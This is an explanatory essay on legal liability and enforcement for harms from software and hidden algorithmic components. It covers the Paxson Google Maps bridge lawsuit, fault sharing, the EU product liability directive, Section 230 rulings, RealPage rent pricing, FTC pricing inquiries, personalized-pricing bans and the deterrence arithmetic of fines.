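In September 2023 Paxson's widow sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and three other defendants who she says were responsible for the bridge or the land around it. The alleged fault in Google's navigation was outdated map data. The family's case does not depend on an error by a machine-learned model, since any route finder might pick a bridge that its map lists as open.

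Only Google could change its map, but it did not control the bridge. It is harder to say who did. The bridge stood on a private road that, according to the family's lawyers, the developers never handed over to the state. The developers' partnership had dissolved. WCNC Charlotte (2023) reported that Catawba County and the state transportation department both said they had no authority to repair the bridge.

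Anyone who knew that the road ended in a 20-foot drop could foresee that a stranger might drive off it at night. Whoever was responsible for the bridge had nine years to find out about the drop. Google could foresee in a general way that some bridges on its map no longer existed, but that is true of every large map and doesn't show carelessness.

The family's strongest point against Google is that the company had been specifically warned. In September 2020 a Hickory resident used the "suggest an edit" feature in Google Maps to report that the app was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge, according to an Associated Press story by Schoenbaum (2023). The same person complained again in November, and an email from Google that month confirms that it had received the report and was reviewing it. The lawsuit claims that Google did nothing more. The correct information was available, since the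 rival app MapQuest showed a gap where the bridge had been.

Paxson seems to have had no warning. Barricades normally blocked the road, but the State Highway Patrol said they had been vandalized and were missing that night, according to Mahoning Matters' *Dad of 2 died after driving off collapsed bridge, family says* (2023).

To compare the costs of prevention, lawyers often use a rule that the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is careless if a precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm:

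*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a map shows a missing bridge as open, and this error has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone each year. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the expected loss is $13,000 a year. If checking a user's report takes $20 of an employee's time, checking every report is worthwhile when at least one in 650 concerns a hazard this serious. The probability is a guess, but a map company could estimate it from its records of reports and trips.

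Barriers were also cheap, and neighbors put up concrete ones after Paxson died. Because barriers also protect drivers who don't use an app, the owners probably had the cheapest precaution for this one bridge, but the map company probably has the cheapest one for all the missing bridges in the country.

Profit is the weakest of the five tests. Google earns money from Maps, which Paxson used for free, and the developers earned money by selling houses. One of the family's lawyers said of the developers' responsibility, "It doesn't end when they sell the houses." Profit is a good reason to make a business pay for the accidents it causes, but it doesn't show who was careless.

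If the family can prove what it alleges, both the missing barriers and the unanswered reports were serious failures, and neither excuses the other. But no court ruling on those claims, and no settlement, appears to have been made public. In 2023 Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. According to Hiru News, its app apparently kept showing the bridge as usable until a few days after the family sued.

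### Shares, and a party that can't pay

Many US states ask a jury to give each party a percentage of the fault. In an invented case that resembles Paxson's, with a loss of $10 million, the jury finds the bridge's owners 50% responsible for leaving a deadly drop open for years, the map company 40% for ignoring two reports, and the driver 10% for driving too fast in the rain. The owners owe $5 million, the map company owes $4 million, and the driver's family bears the remaining $1 million.

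These figures are judgments, and one fact can change them a good deal. The map company's share might fall to 15% if nobody had reported the bridge, or rise to 60% if the company's records showed that an employee had read the report and closed it without investigating.

Now suppose the owners are bankrupt and uninsured. What happens to their $5 million depends on the state's rule.

| Rule for the unpaid share | Map company pays | Family bears |
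|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $4 million | $6 million |
| California: joint liability for financial losses only | $6 million | $4 million |
| The others absorb it in proportion to their fault | $8 million | $2 million |
| Joint liability for everything | $9 million | $1 million |

The California row assumes that $4 million of the loss is financial, such as lost earnings, and $6 million is for things like the loss of a father's companionship. Under the last rule, the injured person can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. A map company with 15% of the fault would still pay $9 million if the driver's share stayed at 10%, so the argument over percentages would matter to it only if the owners could pay their share.

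North Carolina wouldn't use these percentages. It is one of the few US states where an injured person who was even slightly careless normally loses a negligence claim entirely, so a finding that the driver was 10% at fault would leave the family with nothing. There is an exception if the defendant's conduct was much worse than ordinary carelessness, which may be one reason Paxson's widow accuses all the defendants of gross negligence and willful misconduct. If the driver was not careless, the family can collect the full damages from any defendant found liable. That defendant can then recover equal shares from the other liable defendants, regardless of their degrees of fault.

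### Where a negligence claim stops

In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, broke it and thereby caused a loss. Claims about bad directions can fail because the injured person cannot show that the defendant owed them this duty.

In 2011 a Utah court dismissed a claim by Lauren Rosenberg, who was hit by a car while following Google's walking directions along a highway. The judge reasoned that a business publishing information to the general public owes little or no duty to each reader, as *Injured Pedestrian Can't Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information* explains on Eric Goldman's blog. The judge also found that Google didn't have to expect someone to cross a road without looking for cars, according to the ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects "Negligent Directions" Claim Against Google*. The court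 did not rule on Google's argument that the First Amendment protected its directions.

This was a ruling by one trial court in another state, and Paxson's case differs in two important ways. Rosenberg could see the traffic, but a driver on a dark road couldn't easily see that a bridge was missing. The Paxson family also says that Google knew about this hazard.

Older cases offer a better comparison. In the 1980s US federal appeals courts treated printed aeronautical charts as products, so the maker of a faulty chart could be liable after a plane crash. In 1991 one of those courts refused to treat an encyclopedia of mushrooms as a product, although two readers had needed liver transplants after relying on it. The judges compared charts to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. An app that tells a driver when to turn is much more like a chart. But North Carolina does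 not hold makers of defective products liable without fault, so the family must prove carelessness.

Negligence law offers little help to a shopper who paid 80 cents too much for eggs. Courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial losses, leaving them to contract and consumer protection law.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive 2024/2853, which EU countries must write into national law by December 9, 2026, removes the need to prove carelessness. An injured person has to show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Software counts as a product, whether or not it includes AI. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that, after a correction to the text, the rules cover products that are put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

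Under Article 9, a court can order a company to hand over evidence if the claimant has made a plausible case. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company may also have to organize the evidence so that a judge can understand it, which matters for hidden components because most courts couldn't interpret a raw log. Countries are applying this differently, according to the law firm Covington (2025). Denmark's draft law would let courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's would only let them order changes to how a company presents evidence it already has.

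The directive also contains presumptions that a company can try to rebut.

- A court presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
- In cases too complex for the claimant to prove, it can presume a likely defect as well as a likely causal link.

If a driver in an EU country died the way Paxson did, using an app released next year, the directive would cover the death. The software maker would be responsible even for defects that arose after release, including those caused by a failure to update the app, as long as the app was still under its control. The bridge owners' failure to put up barriers wouldn't reduce what the company owed the family, though the company could claim a contribution from the owners afterwards.

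It is less certain whether an outdated map entry is a product defect. The directive's preamble does not treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product, but it lists the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a digital service that can count as part of one. A bridge entry in a navigation app seems closer to traffic data than to an e-book, but a court will eventually have to decide.

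The directive extends to medically recognized psychological harm and the loss of private data, but not to overcharges or other purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise says that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable, even without fault, for injuries the agent causes, but not for money the agent loses.

The rules also depend on national laws that many countries don't yet have. According to Reed Smith, in late summer 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs, and twelve countries had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. People normally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company, so an injured Austrian may have to use the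 old law for a while, though judges must interpret it in line with the directive where they can.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The Italian lawmaker Brando Benifei wants to close the gaps left by the withdrawal (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). In October 2026 members of the European Parliament disagreed about reviving such rules. One Green member rejected the idea that liability holds back innovation, saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

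### Ranking, immunity and free speech in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 can prevent someone from suing a platform over harm from a post that software put at the top of their feed, an obstacle that drivers and shoppers mostly don't face. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Platforms say this covers choosing and ordering posts, because that is what publishers do. Their opponents say the law shouldn't protect the choice, because it is the platform's own act.

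Federal appeals courts disagree about whether recommending content with an algorithm counts as publishing it, but two have ruled for Facebook. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), relatives of people attacked by Hamas argued that Facebook's algorithms had helped the group by recommending its content. The Second Circuit held that arranging other people's posts with an algorithm is still publishing. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting claimed that Facebook's ranking had radicalized the killer. The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result.

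The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok showed her videos of a challenge in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from a few weeks earlier, which had described a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection is TikTok's speech, it isn't information that somebody else provided, so Section 230 doesn't apply to it.

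In July 2025, a New York appeals court refused to follow *Anderson* in suits over a racist mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. It held that Section 230 protected the platforms, and added that if ranking were their own speech, the First Amendment would protect them instead. This reasoning seems too generous to platforms, because the First Amendment doesn't stop all claims over a company's own speech, and *Moody* left open whether it covers feeds that only respond to what users do. The Supreme Court avoided ruling on Section 230 in a 2023 case about YouTube, and courts were still split when two juries found against Meta in March 2026.

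Those juries heard claims about product design instead of particular posts. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) was an early ruling that made such claims possible. The Ninth Circuit allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car traveling at up to 123 miles an hour. Snap had made the filter itself, so the claim did not depend on what anyone had posted. A Georgia couple injured by a teenage driver in 2015 sued over the same filter, although they weren't using it. Snap settled their case without admitting liability just before a trial set for November 2, 2026, according to *Snapchat settles lawsuit over the app's discontinued speed filter* (Manins, 2026).

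Trial judges are now distinguishing claims about a platform's design from claims about the content it carries. In June 2026 the Los Angeles judge in the K.G.M. case rejected Meta's and Google's argument that Section 230 protected them (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). In December 2025 a federal judge in San Jose dismissed a suit by parents who said that Google and TikTok had left up dangerous videos they had reported. The parents called the reporting tools defective, but the judge found that the dispute was about the videos (Drecksler, *Judge dismisses harmful content lawsuit against Google and TikTok*, 2025). A claim about ranking therefore has a better chance if the injured person can show that the design would have been harmful whatever the posts contained.

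People whose content the software hides are in an even weaker position. In 2017 a federal court held that the First Amendment protected Google's search results, according to the law firm WSGR's *District Court Holds Google Search Results Protected By First Amendment* (2017). In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld Google's win over the Republican National Committee, which had complained that Gmail sent its fundraising emails to spam folders. The court held that Google isn't a "common carrier" like an airline or a taxi service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026).

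Immunity is also less likely to help when a company's own AI writes the text, since nobody else provided it. In July 2026 a judge ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### One supplier and many landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024. They alleged that the software used competing landlords' private lease data, so that landlords who should have been undercutting each other were in effect sharing information and raising rents together. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said its customers were free to reject the recommendations.

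When a landlord uses RealPage's rent recommendations, each can easily blame the other. The landlord can say it only accepted a suggested rent, and RealPage can say it only suggested one. A tenant sees one rent from one landlord, and the landlord sees only the recommendations for its own buildings, whereas RealPage could see across the market.

The control test therefore strongly supports holding the supplier responsible, but it doesn't absolve the deployers. Landlords supplied the data, chose the product because it promised higher revenue, and collected the rent. The Justice Department added six large landlords to its suit against RealPage in January 2025. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data when it recommends rents and to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor, but paid no fine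 and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate class action by tenants, more than two dozen companies, most of them landlords, agreed to pay a total of over $141 million.

An ordinary injury claim would have failed here because each tenant's loss was financial and hard to trace. Competition law worked better because it addresses the arrangement among the companies. But it will not help with most hidden components. For example, a grocer that runs a price test using a supplier's software and only its own customers' data has not colluded with anyone.

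### "Only a platform"

A company that connects two groups of people often says that it only runs the technology. Uber made this argument after Emily Normandin-Parker, a 23-year-old passenger, died in 2023. Her friend was sick in the car on the way home from a night out in Orange County, California. The driver stopped in the wedge of road between a highway and a ramp and argued with the friend. He then drove off, leaving two women he knew were drunk, and traffic hit Normandin-Parker.

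Uber said that it was a technology platform connecting riders with independent drivers. The arbitrator, retired judge Richard Stone, rejected this and found Uber "vicariously liable" for the driver's negligence, which means that it is responsible for his carelessness much as an employer would be. Stone ruled this way even though California law lets Uber treat its drivers as independent contractors. He held Uber and the driver jointly responsible for $20 million to each of the victim's parents. Stone made the award in July 2026, and the family's lawyers released it in September, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver's negligence* (2026). Uber says that the arbitrator was wrong.

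The award sets no precedent, and no algorithm contributed to the death. The award's reasoning also only partly covers harms from hidden components, because vicarious liability requires a careless worker. If a courier carefully follows a bad route and hits someone, the delivery company may not be vicariously liable. The injured person would then have to show that the company itself was careless, for example by setting the route finder to ignore the age of map entries.

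### Who should answer first

The reasons for starting with the deployer are mostly practical. Users see its name, it chose the component, and it can usually switch the component off the same day. A shopper who has never heard of the company that built Hillside Market's price model can still complain to Hillside. If the model was at fault, Hillside can recover the money from the supplier under their contract.

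Small deployers object that they can't inspect what they buy, and this is often true. A corner shop can't audit a pricing model any more than it can audit the software in its cash register. But its customers know even less about the model, and the shop at least chose the supplier. The stronger objection, which RealPage illustrates, is that some harms are visible only to the supplier that serves all the deployers.

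A supplier can correct a fault once for all its customers, usually holds the old versions of the model that an investigator needs, and can spread the cost of accidents over every copy it sells. The EU directive mostly follows this reasoning for injuries, although a deployer that sells the software under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

But suppliers don't make all the choices. Hillside's head of pricing set the 80-cent limit, and the courier's employer chose the setting that ignored the age of map entries. If the law made suppliers pay for such choices, they would charge careful customers for the risks that careless ones take, or stop offering the settings. Removing some settings would be an improvement, since a route finder, for example, probably shouldn't have an option to ignore how old its information is.

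Making the supplier and deployer jointly responsible to the affected person suits hidden components best, because that person can't know which company was at fault and shouldn't have to wait for compensation while the two argue. Joint responsibility also deals with the problem of many hands, where so many parties contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. It gives each company a reason to keep records of its own part, since the records will be used to divide the compensation between them later.

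The objection is that a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay the $9 million in the table because the other company is bankrupt. Suppliers might respond by refusing small customers or demanding that they buy insurance. But somebody has to bear the unpaid share, and a supplier can check a customer's finances before signing a contract, whereas the affected person had no say. This argument is much weaker when the companies have no contract with each other. A map company doesn't choose who owns a bridge, so it would be fairer for it to cover only a proportional part of the owners' share, as in the $8 million row.

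Users should rarely be the first held responsible. A driver who follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign has some responsibility, and so does a pricing manager who sees an absurd price and leaves it in place. But a user's share should depend on what they could see and change at the time. Without that limit, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, as it did on the safety driver in Tempe.

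### What contracts can and can't shift

Contracts mostly settle who bears the cost after the injured person has been compensated. A supplier can promise to cover a deployer's losses (an indemnity) or cap its own liability. Suppose a fault in Hillside's price model overcharges customers by 80 cents on each of 375,000 cartons of eggs, or $300,000 in all. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, $20,000, Hillside refunds its customers and bears the remaining $280,000. An indemnity with no cap would shift the whole sum to the supplier, provided it had the money.

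The delivery company and the map company can't use the contract between them against someone who never signed it. A pedestrian hit by a courier can sue both companies, and a regulator can pursue either. Under the EU directive, a company can't limit or exclude its liability to an injured person, even in a contract that person signed.

The directive lets a company that builds a small firm's software into its own product agree not to recover compensation from that firm. The injured person can still claim from either company. Covington reports that Germany's and Slovakia's drafts leave this rule out, and that the German government thinks ordinary contract law already covers it.

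Companies try to shift responsibility to users through their terms of service. Google warns in its terms that actual conditions may differ from the map and that people use Maps at their own risk. Courts in many US states will enforce such a clause against an ordinary negligence claim, but generally not where the company was grossly negligent, which gives Paxson's widow another reason to allege gross negligence. Uber's terms sent the Normandin-Parker case to private arbitration. Uber was still held liable for the $40 million, but because the case was arbitrated, the result binds nobody else.

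Contract terms alone may decide who bears purely financial losses. JPMorgan's terms make customers bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA, and the EU directive won't change that.

Companies can also agree by contract who does what before anything goes wrong. Reed Smith advises them to state who must provide safety and security updates, and to secure access to the information they would need to defend against a claim. For a hidden component, that means each company has the right to see the other's decision records, and both must pause deletion of records when a complaint arrives.

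## Enforcing the duties and repairing the harm

When a hidden component costs many people a little money each, a public agency usually has to bring the case. A shopper who loses 80 cents won't hire a lawyer, and the contract between the grocer and its software supplier gives the shopper nothing to enforce.

### From a press report to a settlement

The case over Target's shopping app is one of the few about hidden pricing to have been resolved. A Minnesota television station found that the app's price for a 55-inch television differed by $100 between the store and its parking lot (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). California district attorneys sued, alleging that the app showed lower prices to people in the parking lot than to people inside. Target settled for $5 million in 2022 (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum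 for bans grows nationwide*). A fixed rule that reads the phone's location would be enough to change prices this way, without machine learning.

Instacart's case is unresolved. The company has paid no penalty for its price tests, which it ended without a court order. In December 2025, days after the volunteers' results came out, Reuters reported that the FTC was asking Instacart about Eversight, its pricing tool, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). At about the same time, Instacart agreed to pay $60 million to settle a separate FTC lawsuit over advertising, refunds and subscription sign-ups, as Diallo (2025) notes in *FTC Says Instacart to Pay $60 Million in Lawsuit Settlement*. In January 2026 New York's attorney general wrote to Instacart demanding information about the tests and its compliance with the state's disclosure law.

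New York's disclosure law covers only prices set with personal data, so the answer to the state's inquiry depends on Instacart's records of how the software grouped shoppers.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can start with a request for information or a cease-and-desist notice that lists the suspected violations. It can also issue a subpoena. If the company won't settle, the department can sue in state court for an order to stop, repayment to customers and civil penalties, as WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) explains. The law firm advises companies to list their pricing algorithms now and decide which records they would have to preserve.

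### What the FTC has demanded

On October 28, 2026, the FTC sent orders to the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue, the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart, and the retailers Walmart and Target. The companies must document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set or adjust prices. The ride-hailing and delivery companies must do the same for workers' pay. James reports that each company has 45 days to respond after receiving its order, which means December 12 for any that received it the same day.

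The orders rely on Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency compel answers for a study without suspecting a violation, and they do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. If a company refuses to answer, the FTC can ask a federal court to make it comply. A study can also cover companies that the FTC can't sue. The law firm Wiley notes in *Personalized Pricing Scrutiny Expands as FTC Previews Activity* that the agency has no enforcement authority over airlines, for example. Wiley also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in an interview that the agency has separate enforcement investigations under way.

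The questions about pay may be the most useful. A courier sees only their own offer for a delivery and can't tell whether another courier would have been offered more. Ferguson wants to know whether companies use personal data to estimate the lowest pay a worker will accept.

The FTC had studied the subject once before. In July 2024, under its previous chair, Lina Khan, it sent orders to eight companies that supplied pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and McKinsey. It asked them to list each product with its intended uses, type of algorithm and input data. The agency published preliminary findings in January 2025, days before Khan left. According to TechSpot, the agency found that companies could use personal data to charge more to people who seem new to a market, such as first-time car buyers. Ferguson, who had objected to the publication, then closed the study,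 and the FTC never released a full report.

*FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the FTC as now saying it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from that study. The criticism is fair, but the new study could have the opposite weakness. The 2024 orders went to suppliers, who know what a tool can do, while the 2026 orders go mostly to deployers, who know which settings they chose. If a retailer answers that an outside company's model picked its prices, the FTC will have to question that company too.

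Overcharged shoppers probably won't see the companies' answers soon. The FTC has set no public timetable, and the 2024 order promised companies ten days' notice before the agency disclosed anything they had marked confidential.

### Choosing the law to enforce

California's attorney general relied on a different law, the state's privacy law, which limits companies to uses of personal data that are compatible with what customers would reasonably expect. In an investigative sweep that started in January 2026, the office wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels to ask how they use shopping history, location and other personal data to set prices, and what price experiments they had run. An investigator using this law doesn't have to prove that anyone paid too much.

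The same $4.79 price could break several laws, and which one the agency chooses to enforce determines what it must prove and what money it can ask for.

| Law | What the agency must show | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | The company misled customers or treated them unfairly | Rarely any for a first offense unless the company settles |
| US subscription law and fees rule | The company hid terms or fees | Refunds, and penalties above $50,000 per violation |
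| New York disclosure law | Personal data set the price and the notice was missing | Up to $1,000 per violation |
| California privacy law | The company used data in a way customers would not expect | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |

The FTC's proposed policy on personalized pricing lists the subscription law and the fees rule as further grounds for a case, according to the law firm InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*. These two cover only some businesses, such as those selling subscriptions, event tickets or short stays. A grocer's egg sales would normally fall outside both, so the FTC would have to rely on Section 5, which offers the least money of the laws in the table.

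### Bans on personalized pricing

The FTC acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to prohibit personalized pricing in all circumstances. States and cities have gone further.

| | Whose prices | Main exceptions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Large grocery stores and food delivery services | Loyalty programs and promotions | October 1, 2026 |
| Seattle | Grocery chains with at least 20 stores worldwide | Ordinary loyalty programs, discounts for broad groups | September 1, 2027 |
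| New York City | Most businesses | Genuine discounts and rewards, some credit and insurance | Awaiting the mayor |
| New York State | Most businesses | Genuine discounts | 180 days after the governor signs, if she does |

New York's City Council passed its ban 44 to 5 on November 12. In early December, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting the mayor's decision. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports it, and under the city's charter a bill becomes law if the mayor does nothing for 30 days.

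The state's One Fair Price Act is less certain. If Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 31, her last day to act, the ban would begin on June 29, 2027. Advocates told Smalley they worry she will sign it but weaken it through amendments.

The bans differ most in their penalties. New York City could fine a company up to $1,000 per violation. In the bill as introduced, fines started at $150 and reached $1,000 only after repeated violations, according to NetChoice, a technology trade group. Maryland's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for a first violation and up to $25,000 for a repeat violation. New Jersey's Fair Price Protection Act allows penalties of up to $50,000 per violation and lets individuals sue for three times their losses, Forkast reports.

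The attorney general and local governments would enforce New York State's bill. Legislators removed a clause that would have let customers sue, and in *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing*, Consumer Reports asks the governor to restore it. New York City's consumer agency, DCWP, also wanted customers to be able to sue, according to its testimony on the city bill. NetChoice warned that this would invite speculative lawsuits. For small overcharges, the right to sue matters mainly if customers can sue as a group, because triple damages for an 80-cent overcharge on a carton of eggs come to $2.40.

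Connecticut also passed a ban in 2026. Retailers there should read the statute rather than assume it matches a neighboring state's, since laws with the same purpose differ on whether they cover delivery apps, hotels or small shops.

All the bans in the table allow discounts, which makes the bans harder to enforce. Hillside Market, the invented grocer, could raise the list price of eggs from $3.99 to $4.79 and then offer most customers a personal "discount" of 80 cents. Everyone would pay the same as when Hillside called the difference a surcharge. The definition in the New York State Senate's bill requires a "genuine reduction in price," which should rule this out, but an investigator could prove the discount wasn't genuine only with a dated price list and a record of how many customers paid the higher price.

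### Who would pay more under a ban

Economists have a good argument against these bans. Suppose a jar of coffee costs a store $3. Ten customers would pay up to $6 for it, and another ten would pay up to $4. If the store must charge everyone the same price, it will charge $6, because ten sales at a $3 profit earn $30, while twenty sales at $4 earn only $20. The second group will then go without coffee. If the store can charge each group a different price, it can sell to both, and a price slightly below $4 leaves the second group better off. The first group pays $6 either way.

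Now suppose that the second group has 25 people. The store earns $35 by charging everyone $4, which beats the $30 it would earn at $6. With personalized prices, the ten customers willing to pay $6 each pay $2 more, and nobody pays less. In this example, a ban on personalized prices helps customers when the second group is more than twice the size of the first. Otherwise it hurts some customers without helping any. A rival store next door would change the result, since the first group could buy there.

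Business groups expect to lose real discounts. The Business Council of New York State (2026) argued that an earlier version of the state bill would have banned offering 10% off to a shopper who had left a winter coat in an online cart. Uber told Kim that the city's ban would make it harder for small restaurants to find customers, because Uber Eats lets restaurants base discounts on a customer's searches and past orders. Council Speaker Julie Menin replied that the bill would not affect discounts. Whether she is right depends on how strictly the city interprets "bona fide."

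According to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*, consumer advocates answer that the companies offer these benefits voluntarily and could withdraw them at any time. This is true, but a discount that might end next year still saves money today. A better reply is that a store can give discounts without knowing much about its customers. Coupons, sales and student prices also reach people who would not pay full price, and customers can see the rules for getting them.

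Nobody knows how much either side has at stake. *Personalized Pricing Antitrust and Policy Considerations in the Age of Personalization* (2025), a consultancy's review, found evidence that truly individual prices were not yet widespread, partly because companies fear a backlash. Smalley also describes the public evidence as limited. If the practice is rare, a ban would eliminate few discounts or surcharges and would mostly stop the practice from growing. The FTC's nine orders could provide much better evidence.

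### Putting the harm right

The $60 million from Instacart is for refunds. The FTC alleged, among other things, that the company advertised free delivery on first orders while charging a mandatory service fee of up to 15%, according to Chain Store Age. Instacart can identify who paid that fee because it charged it openly on each order. A hidden surcharge isn't listed separately on a receipt, so a company can refund it only if it has a record of the default price. With that record, Hillside could credit 80 cents to each affected customer's account without requiring a claim.

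The FTC has found it harder to get refunds in court since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the provision the agency had mostly used does not allow them. The agency can still get refunds by agreement, or where a company has broken a specific rule.

**Civil penalties** punish a company instead of compensating customers. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle claims that its Prime subscription was too difficult to cancel (Insurance Journal, *Instacart to Pay $60 Million in FTC Consumer Protection Case*, 2025). The FTC could seek the penalty because it sued under the subscription law. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone. When the FTC explored a rule on food delivery fees, it noted that a rule would let it seek penalties and make redress easier to obtain. A similar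 rule on personalized pricing would do more than the proposed policy, which creates no new penalties.

An agency can also require the **deletion of data and models**. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters, without telling customers. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent people. A 2023 settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models built from them, and barred it from using the technology for security purposes for five years.

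Deleting only the data would have let the company keep whatever the software had learned from it. But deleting the software also destroys evidence. If Hillside deletes its price model, nobody can replay the decision that set the price of 7F-2093, so an investigator should first have an independent body keep a sealed copy for people who still have claims. The model's prices may also remain in use after it is deleted if managers have copied them into the ordinary price list.

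Sometimes the useful remedy is a **change to the product**. In 2022 the US Justice Department settled a case about Facebook's housing ads. Advertisers chose whom they wanted to reach, but a machine-learned system decided which of those people saw each ad, and the department alleged that the system took race and sex into account. Meta agreed to build a system that would narrow the differences in sex and race between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who saw it. By the end of 2023, the gap by sex had to be no more than 10% for about 92% of the larger housing ads, and the gap by race had to be that small for 81%. The civil penalty was $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial amount for Meta, so the engineering targets were the main remedy.

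The Meta settlement, like RealPage's, provided for outside monitoring. An independent reviewer checked every four months whether the system met its targets, and the court kept oversight of the agreement until June 2026. Monitors are most useful when they can choose their own samples and run their own tests, because a company that knows when a monitor will visit can behave well just for that visit.

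A company's promise is harder to enforce without an order behind it. If Instacart went back on its promise to show everyone at a store the same prices, the FTC could accuse it of deception but would have to build a new case. An existing order makes the next case much quicker. In 2011 Twitter accepted an FTC order over its handling of private information. It later broke that order by targeting advertisements with phone numbers that people had given it for security, and in 2022 it paid a $150 million penalty.

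For grocery prices, anyone could check compliance by repeating the volunteers' test a few months later without warning the company.

### When breaking the law pays

A fine deters a company if the expected cost of breaking the law exceeds the gain. If *g* is the gain from one violation, *F* is the fine and *p* is the share of violations that end in a fine, then the company loses money by cheating only if

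*p* × *F* > *g*.

At the Seattle Safeway in the Instacart study, the cheapest and most expensive baskets differed by $9.59. If each hidden markup earned a company that much and carried a $1,000 fine, the company would lose money only if an agency proved more than about one in 104 violations.

| Maximum fine | Share an agency must prove, $9.59 basket | Share for eggs at 80 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $150 (New York City's draft, first violation) | 6.4% | 0.53% |
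| $1,000 (New York City, as passed) | 0.96% | 0.08% |
| $10,000 (Maryland, first violation) | 0.096% | 0.008% |
| $50,000 (New Jersey) | 0.019% | 0.0016% |

An agency can collect a fine only if it learns of the practice, chooses to investigate, wins, and has a record of each violation it wants to count, so even the 1% target may be hard to reach. Suppose Hillside gains $959,000 by adding $9.59 to each of 100,000 baskets. If the city has a 20% chance of investigating and a 75% chance of winning if it does, Hillside faces a 15% chance of a fine. With a decision record for every basket, the expected fine is 15% of $100 million, or $15 million, which is far more than Hillside gains by cheating. The table gives the expected fine when some of the records are missing.

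| Decision records that survive | Baskets the city can prove | Expected fine | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | $15,000,000 | No |
| Half | 50,000 | $7,500,000 | No |
| 10% | 10,000 | $1,500,000 | No |
| 5% | 5,000 | $750,000 | Yes |
| None, but outsiders have 193 screenshots | 193 | $28,950 | Yes |

Hillside breaks even when about 6.4% of the records survive, and routine deletion could leave fewer than that. If the markup ran for three years and Hillside deletes records after six months, an investigator who arrives on the last day finds a sixth of them. An investigator who arrives five months later finds one month of records out of 36, or 2.8%, and the expected fine drops to about $417,000.

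Screenshots may be even less useful than the table suggests. Kim reports that the city could fine companies for each transaction, but the Instacart volunteers stopped before paying, so their screenshots may not show a finable transaction. A city lawyer would probably argue, however, that showing the price is enough, since the bill defines surveillance pricing as using data "to offer different prices."

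Fining each violation separately therefore exposes the company with perfect records to a $100 million fine, while the one that kept nothing risks very little. The Partnership for New York City, which represents large employers, told the Council that companies setting millions of individual prices a month would face liability far out of proportion to any harm. On these numbers the objection is reasonable, because $100 million is 104 times what Hillside gained. A judge would probably set a figure well below the $1,000 maximum, but a cautious retailer might still drop a harmless discount program to avoid the risk.

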